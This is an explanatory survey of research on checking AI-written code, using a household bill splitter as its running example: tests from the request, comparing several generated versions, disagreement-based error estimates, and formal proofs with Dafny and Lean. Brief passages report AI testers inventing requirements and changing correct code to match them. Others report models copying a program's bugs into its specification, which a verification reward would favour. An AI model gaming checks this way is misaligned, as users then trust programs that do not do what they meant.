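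For other rules, someone has to decide whether a failure is a real bug, and in a household that can only be the user. If 30% of raw failures are real, the user would see more than two false alarms for every real bug, and even the two researchers in Maaz and colleagues' study often disagreed about which failures were real bugs. Shrinking each failing input to a simpler one helps, since most people can say whether a one-cent bill should produce two cents. But a user who gets several pointless questions will probably start agreeing to whatever the assistant suggests.

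### Tests drawn from the request alone

A few experiments have tested newly generated programs against only the request. The most elaborate is the Property-Generated Solver (*PGS*; He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One model writes a program for a programming problem. A second model, the tester, at first reads only the problem statement and proposes properties the program should have. It discards any property that contradicts the problem's worked examples, adds the rest to the program as checks, and runs the program on inputs it generates. If a check fails, the tester sends the shortest failing input back to the first model, which tries again, up to five times.

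The method assumes that checking is easier than solving. On 100 contest problems, the model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote correct programs for 63%, while its verification was accurate on 87%. The gap was larger on the hard problems, where it wrote correct programs for 32% and verified accurately on 77%. Discarding properties that contradicted the examples raised verification accuracy on the hard problems to 88%.

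He and colleagues also found that 64.4% of the programs passed at first, while 25.3% ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Adding the checks, with no other change, reduced these silent wrong answers to 12.6%, because the rest now stopped with a visible error. About half of the silent errors still got past the checks, on problems stated far more precisely than a typical household request. After repairs, 74.5% of the programs passed.

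In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) used tasks closer to everyday requests. They gave models short descriptions of small functions, including one that splits money into nearly equal parts, and judged the code by rules that the descriptions left out. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts of eight such functions, and 30 broke at least one rule. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 got 54% of its drafts right. On eight other tasks, where the difficulty was a well-defined calculation, the researchers found no bugs in 45 programs.

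This experiment provides some of the evidence that the theory of failure rates lacked. Current models rarely get a clearly described calculation wrong. The draft money splitter shown in Haeri and Ghelichi's paper distributes the leftover cents correctly, so a modern assistant might well avoid the missing cent without any test. The draft's mistake was to return an empty list when asked to split money among zero people, where the hidden rules required an error message. Many of the other bugs also involved invalid inputs, such as page zero of a list. An owner may never enter these, so a program that counts as buggy in this experiment can easily have a low failure rate when its owner uses it.

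Haeri and Ghelichi then compared ways of testing the 30 buggy drafts:

| What the tester had | Buggy drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The request, with properties checked on random inputs | 28 of 30 |
| The request and the full list of rules | 30 of 30 |

Properties written from the request alone were very good at finding bugs, but they also caused false alarms. Two of the 15 sets of property tests rejected a correct program because it accepted "IIII" as a Roman numeral for four, which the hidden rules allowed. An instruction to test edge cases also led to invented requirements. In one task, an hour should have been written as "1h", but the tester expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the program to match.

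The right rule can also differ between users. Haeri and Ghelichi's rules for splitting money require an error when the total is negative, which is reasonable for a restaurant bill but wrong for flatmates sharing a refund from their energy supplier. No tester could know which applies from the words "split the bill". When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the tester's list, the tester caught only 6 of the 30. Rules that a model worked out by itself from the request recovered only part of the benefit, because they mostly restated the normal case.

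Shukla and colleagues tested 25 whole applications that coding agents had built from detailed requirements documents, including imitations of Instagram and Discord. They had Claude Opus 5 test each application in two ways. One agent wrote its properties from the requirements before looking at the code, while the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 distinct bugs, or about seven per application. Both agents found 70 of these, the requirements-first agent found another 56, and the code-only agent found the other 43. A model did the final judging, and the researchers checked 25 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with them all.

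Tests based on the requirements mostly found bugs in what the application does. In the Instagram clone, a request to follow a private account stayed pending even after the account became public and the user tried again. Tests based on the code more often found bugs in the handling of odd inputs, such as a shop that turned an empty quantity into an order for one item. Finding both kinds of bugs requires both ways of testing, which costs very little for a program as small as the bill splitter.

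One bug that both agents found shows the risk of trusting the code. The Discord imitation had two conflicting copies of a rule about who may remove whom from a group. The agent with only the code proposed changing the correct copy, while the agent with the requirements changed the wrong one.

A household request is much shorter than a requirements document, and Shukla and colleagues expect their method to get worse when the specification gives little detail. The assistant could write out the missing rules before it writes the program and ask the user about the doubtful ones. The user can answer a question like "Does everyone pay the same part of the standing charge?" in a few seconds. But the assistant has to think of the question first, and Haeri and Ghelichi's result suggests that models often miss the rules that matter.

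The user could instead supply a worked example, which the tester can use as He and colleagues use the examples in contest problems. Suppose the user adds last month's bill to the request, with a total of 90.00 split into shares of 42.00, 30.00 and 18.00 for 30, 20 and 10 nights. These shares aren't proportional to the nights, so the tester has to drop the property that they should be, and the assistant has a reason to ask why they aren't 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00. The user only needs to have split one such bill correctly by hand, and doesn't need to know that the standing charge is the difficult part.

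## Experiments on redundancy: generating the program several times and comparing

Even if the user has no worked example to offer and the assistant doesn't think of the right questions, the assistant can write the program several times from the same request, run every version on the same inputs, and treat any disagreement as a warning. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, because if only one answer can be right and two versions differ, at least one of them is wrong.

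Three versions of the bill splitter would probably agree on a bill of 90.00 when everyone was home equally often. On a bill of 100.00, a version that rounds each share separately comes out a cent short, while a more careful version gives the full total. In a month when the flat was empty, one version might crash, another charge nobody, and the third split the bill equally. A tester who includes an empty month in the inputs can notice this difference without having a rule for such months.

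Some disagreements between versions are harmless. For example, two correct versions may charge the leftover cent to different flatmates, because the request doesn't specify who pays it. But a tester who ignores all one-cent differences to avoid these false alarms will also overlook a cent that is missing from the total.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers were already comparing the outputs of separately written programs in the 1980s, a technique called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and that the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Other designs run three or more versions and use the majority output. The case for all these designs assumed that versions fail independently.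 If each version fails once in 1,000 runs, two independent versions fail together only once in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

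Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and other students forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They concluded that N-version programming might still be useful, but that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently.

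### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided a model that explains this. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everybody. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write for the task. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the probability that both fail on a random input is

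E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would give only E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half of all programs fail on any given input from a hard tenth, and none fail on the rest. A typical program then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they do so on 2.5%, because half of all programs fail on each hard input.

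In this example, a majority vote among three programs is no more reliable than a single program. The majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs, so the vote also fails on 5% of all inputs. Comparing the programs' answers works much better. Five programs all fail on only one hard input in 32, or 0.3% of all inputs. On every other hard input, at least one program is right, so any wrong answers show up as a disagreement. This depends on some programs being right. If nine programs in ten failed on each hard input, all five would fail on 59% of the hard inputs.

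One remedy is to make the programmers work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The probability that both fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

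For the bill splitter, changing the programming language could be enough to expose the error with refunds. When a refund of −100.00 is split three ways in whole cents, Java drops the fraction, so careless code loses a cent. Python rounds each share down to −33.34, and the same code correctly distributes the remaining 0.02. The two versions therefore give different results for refunds, although their instructions look the same.

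### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile task to five AI coding agents running 23 models between them, in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of those programs, 27 never failed on a million inputs, a larger share than among the students' programs.

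Their failures were still correlated. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which gives too large a circle if the triangle has an obtuse angle. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of imperfect programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

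Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half the total for single programs. Two better programs will always outvote it. The triples that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs and at most 419, so nearly all of them probably contained two programs with the same mistake.

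A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five languages. After programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, 88% of the rest were fully correct on average, and voting among five programs raised this to 91%. This increase was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%, and rewording the instructions hardly helped.

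The easiest way for a household to get five versions of a program is to ask one assistant for all of them, but this is also the least effective. Using several models is better, though no combination in the study beat the best single model. The best pair reached 97%, while one of its members reached 98% alone. A user with access to a strong model is better off not letting weaker ones outvote it, but a weaker model's disagreement can still point to a possible error.

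Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second version would be most useful. Even versions that failed on different inputs often failed for the same reason. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error in reasoning about a grid.

### Comparing AI programs with human ones

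Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI programs with human ones from before AI assistants became common. They took three tasks from an online programming contest site:

- *3n+1*, which asks for the longest chain produced by a simple arithmetic rule, starting from any number in a given range
- *Factovisors*, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another
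- *Factors and Factorials*, which asks how often each prime number occurs in a factorial

Fourteen models wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, up to 2,000 per model for each task. Five were commercial models and nine had downloadable weights. After removing programs that failed every test, the researchers measured the reliability improvement ratio

R = average failure rate of single programs ÷ average failure rate of pairs

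A pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input. In the example with the hard tenth of inputs, R, the failure rate of one program divided by that of the pair, is 0.05 ÷ 0.025 = 2. It would be 20 if the programs failed independently. If a tester raises an alarm whenever the two programs disagree, undetected failures fall by at least a factor of R, because an error can escape only if both programs are wrong.

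To compare groups of programs fairly, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst programs in each group until the average failure rates matched.

| Task and failure rate of single programs | R, two human programs | R, two AI programs | R, one of each | R under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
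| Factors and Factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | no figure given | 100,000 |

Where figures are available, pairing a human program with an AI program worked best, as one would expect from Littlewood and Miller's model. The 3n+1 task shows why. On 3,725 of its 5,000 tests, about 43% of human programs failed, but only 2.5% of those by commercial models. Exactly the same number of tests give the larger number first, so the human programmers had apparently assumed that the smaller number would come first. Commercial models rarely made this mistake, perhaps because their training data described it. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these tasks in training.

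Using different languages also helped on this task. For AI programs that failed once in 20,000 runs, pairing C++ with Java gave an R of 44,378, more than twice the value expected if the programs failed independently. Pairs of human-written programs had an R of 193. Pascal often couldn't be included in such comparisons because the models wrote too few reliable programs in it.

Ratios in the thousands need caution, however. In Factors and Factorials, 1,205 AI programs passed every test. Adding a single imperfect program makes a pool of 1,206, and a pair from that pool fails only if the imperfect program is drawn twice. R then equals the number of programs in the pool, whatever the mistake is, which matches the reported ratio of 1,206. The human pool had 2,091 perfect programs and a ratio of 2,093, so the human programs' apparent advantage there probably reflects only the size of the pool. Almeida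 and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the ratio at such low failure rates.

The figures without this filtering are closer to what a user would get. Almeida and colleagues paired AI programs generated at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, R was 3.5 for 3n+1 and 4.7 for Factovisors. Higher temperatures made the programs more varied, but fewer of them worked at all. For Factors and Factorials, R stayed near 1.15 at every temperature, so adding another program barely helped.

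### When almost every test is hard

The researchers tested all 99 possible inputs for the Factors and Factorials task. On 98 of them, more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed. Human programs failed that often on only four inputs. Of the 6,800 programs that commercial models wrote for this task, 523 passed every test, compared with 5,655 for 3n+1.

Almeida and colleagues link the failures to requirements such as the exact output format that the checker expected. Counting the prime factors of a factorial isn't difficult for these models, but a program that calculates every number correctly can still fail nearly every test if it puts spaces in the wrong places. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is high on almost every input, and one misreading of the task may account for most of the failures.

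The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers kept each human author's first program that passed at least one test, so an author whose first attempt failed every test could still enter with a later one. For a household, misplaced spaces also matter much less than wrong amounts. When comparing versions of the bill splitter, a tester should compare the amounts as numbers, because comparing the text would count "33.3" and "33.30" as a disagreement.

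The result still shows that redundancy helps little when many versions misread the request in the same way. Trying more inputs doesn't solve this either, because the researchers had already tested every input.

### Estimating errors from disagreement

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned disagreement into a measurement. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two programs it writes separately give different outputs on a random input. Its *error* is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so

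incoherence ≤ error + error = 2 × error

If two versions of the bill splitter disagree on 10% of bills, their average failure rate must be at least 5%. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit, since programs that always agree can have any error rate.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. With GPT-4o, two programs revealed 40% and 33% of these tasks, respectively, and fifty revealed about 82% in both collections. The programs cost about a fifth of a cent each.

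Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm. That is true if each input has exactly one right output, as they assume. The bill splitter breaks this assumption, because two versions can give the leftover cent to different people and both be right.

The method also worked worst on some of the best models. These are the HumanEval results for three of the 16:

| Model | Average error | Tasks with errors that disagreement revealed | Average error when all programs agreed |
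|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Llama, a small model, made many varied mistakes, so its programs agreed mostly on tasks it could do. Claude made fewer mistakes but repeated them more consistently, so learning that ten of its programs agreed lowered the expected error only from 6.3% to 6.0%. All three models are old now, and some newer ones may vary more, but a user shouldn't assume that agreement means more when it comes from a better model.

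Some of these errors may not come from the models. Valentin and colleagues note that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions can contain mistakes. Ten programs may therefore have implemented the same sensible reading of a task, but not the one its author intended. For a user, this is still a failure and an example of the intent gap.

### Judging one program by its outputs

In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) object that comparing versions requires several programs and works only if the wrong ones behave differently. Their method, TRAILS, needs only one program. A model reads the task description, lists different kinds of input and writes examples of each. TRAILS runs the program on these examples, then shows a model the description with each input and its output, and asks whether the output is right. It accepts the program if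 the model approves at least 80% of the outputs, the threshold that worked best overall.

The judging model is never given the code, because code can mislead it. In one example, a program had to name the winner of a coin game. A model given the code accepted "Bob" as the winner, although Alice goes first under the rules and should have won. Given only the rules, the input and the output, it detected the contradiction.

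Tambon and Papadakis tested three mid-sized open models on two sets of contest programs. They scored the verdicts with a correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On LiveCodeBench, the easier set, TRAILS scored between 0.51 and 0.66, while asking a model directly whether the code was correct scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On CoCoClaNeL, the harder set, TRAILS scored between 0.25 and 0.43, and asking directly scored between 0.19 and 0.33. TRAILS used more than ten times as much text per task. Stronger models would probably do better, but they did not test any.

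TRAILS has two weaknesses that matter for household programs. It discards any input that crashes the program, because a crash doesn't show whether the program or the input is at fault. If the bill splitter crashes in an empty month, TRAILS discards the test that would have revealed the bug. The 80% threshold also allows a program to pass with one wrong output in ten. A household would do better to check every output the model rejects.

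### When every version makes the same mistake

None of these methods is likely to catch the standing-charge error. If the assistant writes five versions from the request to split the bills by nights, all five may divide the standing charge by nights too. They would then agree on a million bills, with zero incoherence, but be wrong on every bill with a standing charge unless all three flatmates were home equally often. A judge given only the request, the total and the nights would also approve the outputs.

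Disagreement between versions is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement. It shows that at least one version is wrong or that the request leaves something open, and it gives the assistant a specific bill to show the user. Agreement makes it less likely that one version contains an error the others don't have. It can't show that the versions do what the user meant, since they were all generated from the same sentence.

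More variety between versions might help if the assistant let them differ in the inputs they take. Valentin and colleagues told the models exactly what inputs each program should take, which made outputs easy to compare but fixed part of the design in advance. A household request leaves the inputs open. If four versions of the bill splitter ask for a total and one also asks for the standing charge, that difference is worth raising with the user before comparing outputs. These experiments did not test whether models would differ in this way often enough to be useful.

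## Experiments on proof: showing that code meets a specification, and getting the specification right

Testing the bill splitter on a million bills doesn't establish what it will do on the next one. A proof covers every possible bill, including those that no tester thought of. Writing such a proof is called program verification, or formal verification, and it used to take so much more work than writing the program that few people tried it. AI models can now write many of these proofs, which makes them practical for a household. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and somebody still has to get the specification right.

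### How a verifier checks a program

A specification here combines a precondition, like the one in a property-based test, with a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the result. A *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

Below is a specification of the repaired bill splitter in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amounts are in cents, `Sum` adds up a list, and `Abs` gives a number's absolute value.

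```dafny
method Split(total: int, nights: seq<nat>) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires Sum(nights) > 0
  ensures |shares| == |nights|
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nights| ==>
    Abs(shares[i] * Sum(nights) - total * nights[i]) < Sum(nights)
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition that someone was home for at least one night. The `ensures` lines give the postcondition. There must be one share per flatmate, the shares must add up to the total (the *sum rule*), and each share must be less than a cent away from its exact value (the *one-cent rule*). The exact value is total × the flatmate's nights ÷ the sum of everyone's nights. The last line multiplies everything by that sum to avoid fractions.

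A verifier can work through simple code line by line, but a loop may repeat any number of times. The programmer therefore adds a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. The repaired program rounds each share down and then hands out the leftover cents in a loop, one per pass. A suitable invariant is that the shares plus the cents still left equal the total. The verifier turns this into three claims:

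1. Before the loop, the cents left are the total minus the shares, so the two add up to the total.
2. Each pass adds one cent to a share and takes one from the cents left, so if the two added up to the total before the pass, they still do.
3. When no cents are left, the shares alone equal the total, which is the sum rule.

The verifier passes claims like these to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a claim false. If the solver proves, without anyone running the program, that there are no such values, the claim holds for every bill. The verifier accepts a program only when the solver has proved all its claims. A rejection is weaker evidence, because the solver may have stopped without reaching an answer, as Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Harness*.

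### A proof for the bill splitter

The one-cent rule takes a little more arithmetic. Let N be the number of nights for all flatmates together. Dividing total × nights by N gives each flatmate's rounded-down share and a remainder r, which is at least 0 and less than N. Adding this up over the three flatmates gives

leftover cents = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) ÷ N

For the bill of 618.34 with 23, 4 and 17 nights, N is 44 and the remainders are 14, 12 and 18. They add up to 44, so one cent is left over.

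Every remainder is less than N, so if any cents are left over, there are fewer of them than flatmates with a remainder above zero. The program can therefore charge each leftover cent to a different one of these flatmates. Someone who isn't charged an extra cent pays r/N of a cent too little, and someone who is pays (N − r)/N of a cent too much. Both amounts are less than a cent. Solvers often have difficulty proving claims that multiply unknown numbers, so Dafny would probably need some of these steps as hints, which an assistant can write.

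The argument does not depend on the total being positive, so it also covers refunds, as long as division rounds down. If the language drops the fraction instead, the verifier would fail to prove the sum rule, and the programmer would learn of the lost cent without testing a refund. If the programmer left out the `requires` line, the verifier would also catch the problem of the empty flat, rejecting the program because it divides by a number that might be zero.

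As in testing, the sum rule alone isn't enough. The verifier would accept a program that charges everything to the first flatmate, and that program is easier to prove correct than the real one. The one-cent rule excludes such a program. The original program, which rounds each share separately, satisfies the one-cent rule but breaks the sum rule.

### What models can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, coined "vericoding" for having a model write code and a proof from a formal specification, as opposed to vibe coding from a description. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and Lean (a proof assistant in which the model has to write most of the proof itself). Nine models tried to fill in the missing code and proofs. For most tasks they had five attempts, and each retry included the error messages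 from the previous attempt.

| System | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

These results, from September 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. CLEVER is a better guide to 2026. It describes 161 small functions in ordinary language, and for each one a model must write a specification, the code and the proofs in Lean. In the first tests, the best model succeeded on 1 of the 161.

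In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the same tasks to coding agents equipped with Lean tools. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification and proved that its code met it for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2%). Codex with GPT-5.4 did so for 90.4%. The agents judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's. CLEVER's own criterion also requires the agent to prove that its specification is equivalent to one written by a human, and Claude met that stricter criterion on 59 of 161 tasks.

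Much of the difference came from errors in the human specifications. Sosso and colleagues found 80 of the 161 to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the human author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For another 13 tasks, the description had more than one reasonable reading. The agents didn't always notice a faulty specification while proving code against it, and Claude completed proofs for 34 of the faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues had similar trouble. In a sample of solved tasks that they inspected by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

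AI-written proofs now also cover real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, with more than three million lines of Lean proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

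Success rates on harder problems are still low when the model starts from an ordinary description. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end success rate of 7.8% on 687 LeetCode problems in Rust for its system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7. The best previous result it cites is 5.5%. The bill splitter is much closer to a CLEVER task than to these LeetCode problems.

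### Verified programs with nothing to prove

A program can also be called "verified" when little has been proved about it. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that generates Dafny code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had still checked properties such as whether their loops end, but it hadn't proved anything general about their answers. The earlier system wasn't designed to write postconditions, and Vempaty and colleagues criticize the practice of reporting only an acceptance rate.

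Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification.

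Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that a Java verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to specify, so the verifier had checked a different program. Only 35.6% of the specifications both allowed most correct outputs and excluded most wrong ones. Several of the six models, including GPT-4o, were already old at the time of the study, so newer models may do better, but a verifier would still accept an empty specification from them.

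### Testing the specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, March 2026) argues that the intent gap is the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. Assistants produce code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right and passes a few tests. Tools for checking code against a specification have existed for decades, but there is rarely a specification to check against. Lahiri therefore wants AI to help people state what the code should do in a form that a computer can check.

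Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or leave out any number that appeared twice (1, 3, 4). A verifier can check a program against either reading, but it can't determine which one the user wanted.

A specification can repeat the assistant's misunderstanding of a request, just as its comments and tests can. Lahiri accepts that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right, but proposes two tests that find many bad ones. Both use examples of inputs with their correct outputs:

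- A specification is *sound* if it accepts the correct output of every example.
- It is *complete* if it rejects wrong outputs. To measure this, a tester alters each correct output and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects.

Neither test needs a finished program. In one case, GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated completeness test found the error. The specification should also have required the result to include every element that appears in both lists.

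For the bill splitter, the completeness test depends heavily on how the tester alters the outputs. If the tester changes only one share at a time, the sum rule alone rejects every altered output and gets a perfect score, even though it would accept charging everything to one flatmate. The test exposes this weakness only if the tester moves money from one flatmate to another. Lahiri says that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI make, which requires some idea of what those mistakes are.

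The soundness test can catch the standing-charge error if the user supplies last month's bill with the correct shares. The one-cent rule rejects those shares, so the assistant finds the error in its specification before it writes any code.

Misu and colleagues built similar tests into a tool that also checks preconditions. When Codex and Claude Code could use its scores as feedback, they wrote adequate specifications for more tasks. But the tool got its correct outputs by running a program known to be right. A household has no such program, only the few examples that the user works out by hand or, as in Lahiri's TiCoder system, approves after the assistant proposes them.

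### When the specification becomes the program

Lahiri's most complete success is 3DGen, a system for writing parsers. A parser reads incoming data and checks that it has the right format, and mistakes in parsers are a common source of security flaws. Internet standards describe these formats in long documents written in ordinary English. 3DGen uses several AI agents to translate such a document into 3D, a small language for describing data formats. The system then generates test inputs from the description, and the agents use the results to correct the description.

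Once the description is finished, another tool, EverParse, compiles it into a C or Rust parser that is proved to match the description and to handle memory safely. Nobody writes the parser or its proof separately. Lahiri says 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats.

3DGen had two advantages that a household lacks. It worked from standards documents that already state the requirements in detail, and the 3D language can express only one kind of program, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. The nearest household equivalent may be a spreadsheet template for dividing costs, in which the user marks each line of the bill as "by nights" or "equally". The template would settle how to divide the standing charge, because the user would have to choose an option for it. This approach wouldn't help with requests that no template covers.

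### Specifications for 1,403 C programs

Assistants often write the code first, then write the specification while able to see the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that code may be wrong, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They used 500 programming contest problems and 1,403 human-written C programs, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave three models each problem description with a program, without saying whether the program was correct. Each model wrote a specification, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against it.

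A faithful specification should pass correct programs and fail incorrect ones. An incorrect program can pass either because the specification is too weak to expose the error or because the model copied the error from the code into the specification. To tell which had happened, the researchers ran each specification on up to 40 test cases with known answers.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
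|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that passed | 126 of 500 | 73 of 500 | 78 of 500 |
| Incorrect programs that passed | 33 of 903 | 83 of 903 | 69 of 903 |
| – specification copied the error | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| – specification too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Incorrect programs given a faithful specification | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a faithful specification. Many of the others failed verification for the wrong reasons, such as a syntax error or a requirement that wasn't in the problem. GPT-5.5 passed the fewest incorrect programs, but in 27 of those 33 cases it had copied the program's error into the specification. Stronger models may make this mistake less often, but it may be no easier to spot, since a specification that copies an error can be long and detailed.

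The original bill splitter shows how this happens. A model reading its code might specify that each share is total × nights ÷ all nights, rounded to the nearest cent. The program does exactly that, so the verifier accepts it despite the missing cent.

A pass is more reliable with some models than with others. If half of all programs were correct, the table's rates imply that 13% of the programs that passed with GPT-5.5 would be wrong, compared with 39% of those that passed with GPT-5.4-mini.

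Copying the specification from the code also makes proofs easier. Across the three models, 23% of the correct programs passed verification when the model saw only the code, 18% when it saw the code and the description, and 9% when it saw only the description and the form of the inputs and outputs. One program counted the cells in a growing diamond with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the same formula as the specification, and the proof was immediate. Given the description as well, it wrote a more faithful specification that built up the count layer by layer, and the solver couldn't prove that the program met it. A system that rewards models for passing verification would favour the copied formula.

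Having the model work out the requirements from the description before looking at the code raised the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts by the three models. Repeated repairs, guided by the verifier's messages and a model acting as judge, raised the number to 799, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the repairs.

The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, and allowed the verifier only 30 seconds per program. They also could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful. The agents in Sosso and colleagues' experiment could reason, use tools and try again, and they wrote valid specifications for nearly all of their simpler tasks. A current assistant with time to think can therefore probably do much better than one quarter.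 The tendency to copy the code's errors into the specification may be harder to remove, because the model can see the code and a copied specification is the easiest to prove.

Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons step by step in plain language about what a program does, without a formal proof. On a sample of 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. On the full set, the formal method with the same model approved 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the incorrect ones. For a user who wants to know whether a program is probably right, HoarePrompt was more useful in this experiment than the formal method.

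### What a proof leaves out

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification, the assumptions and what to include in the model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in presenting this as expert work, but the experiments support their claim. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but takes little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean very different things by the term.

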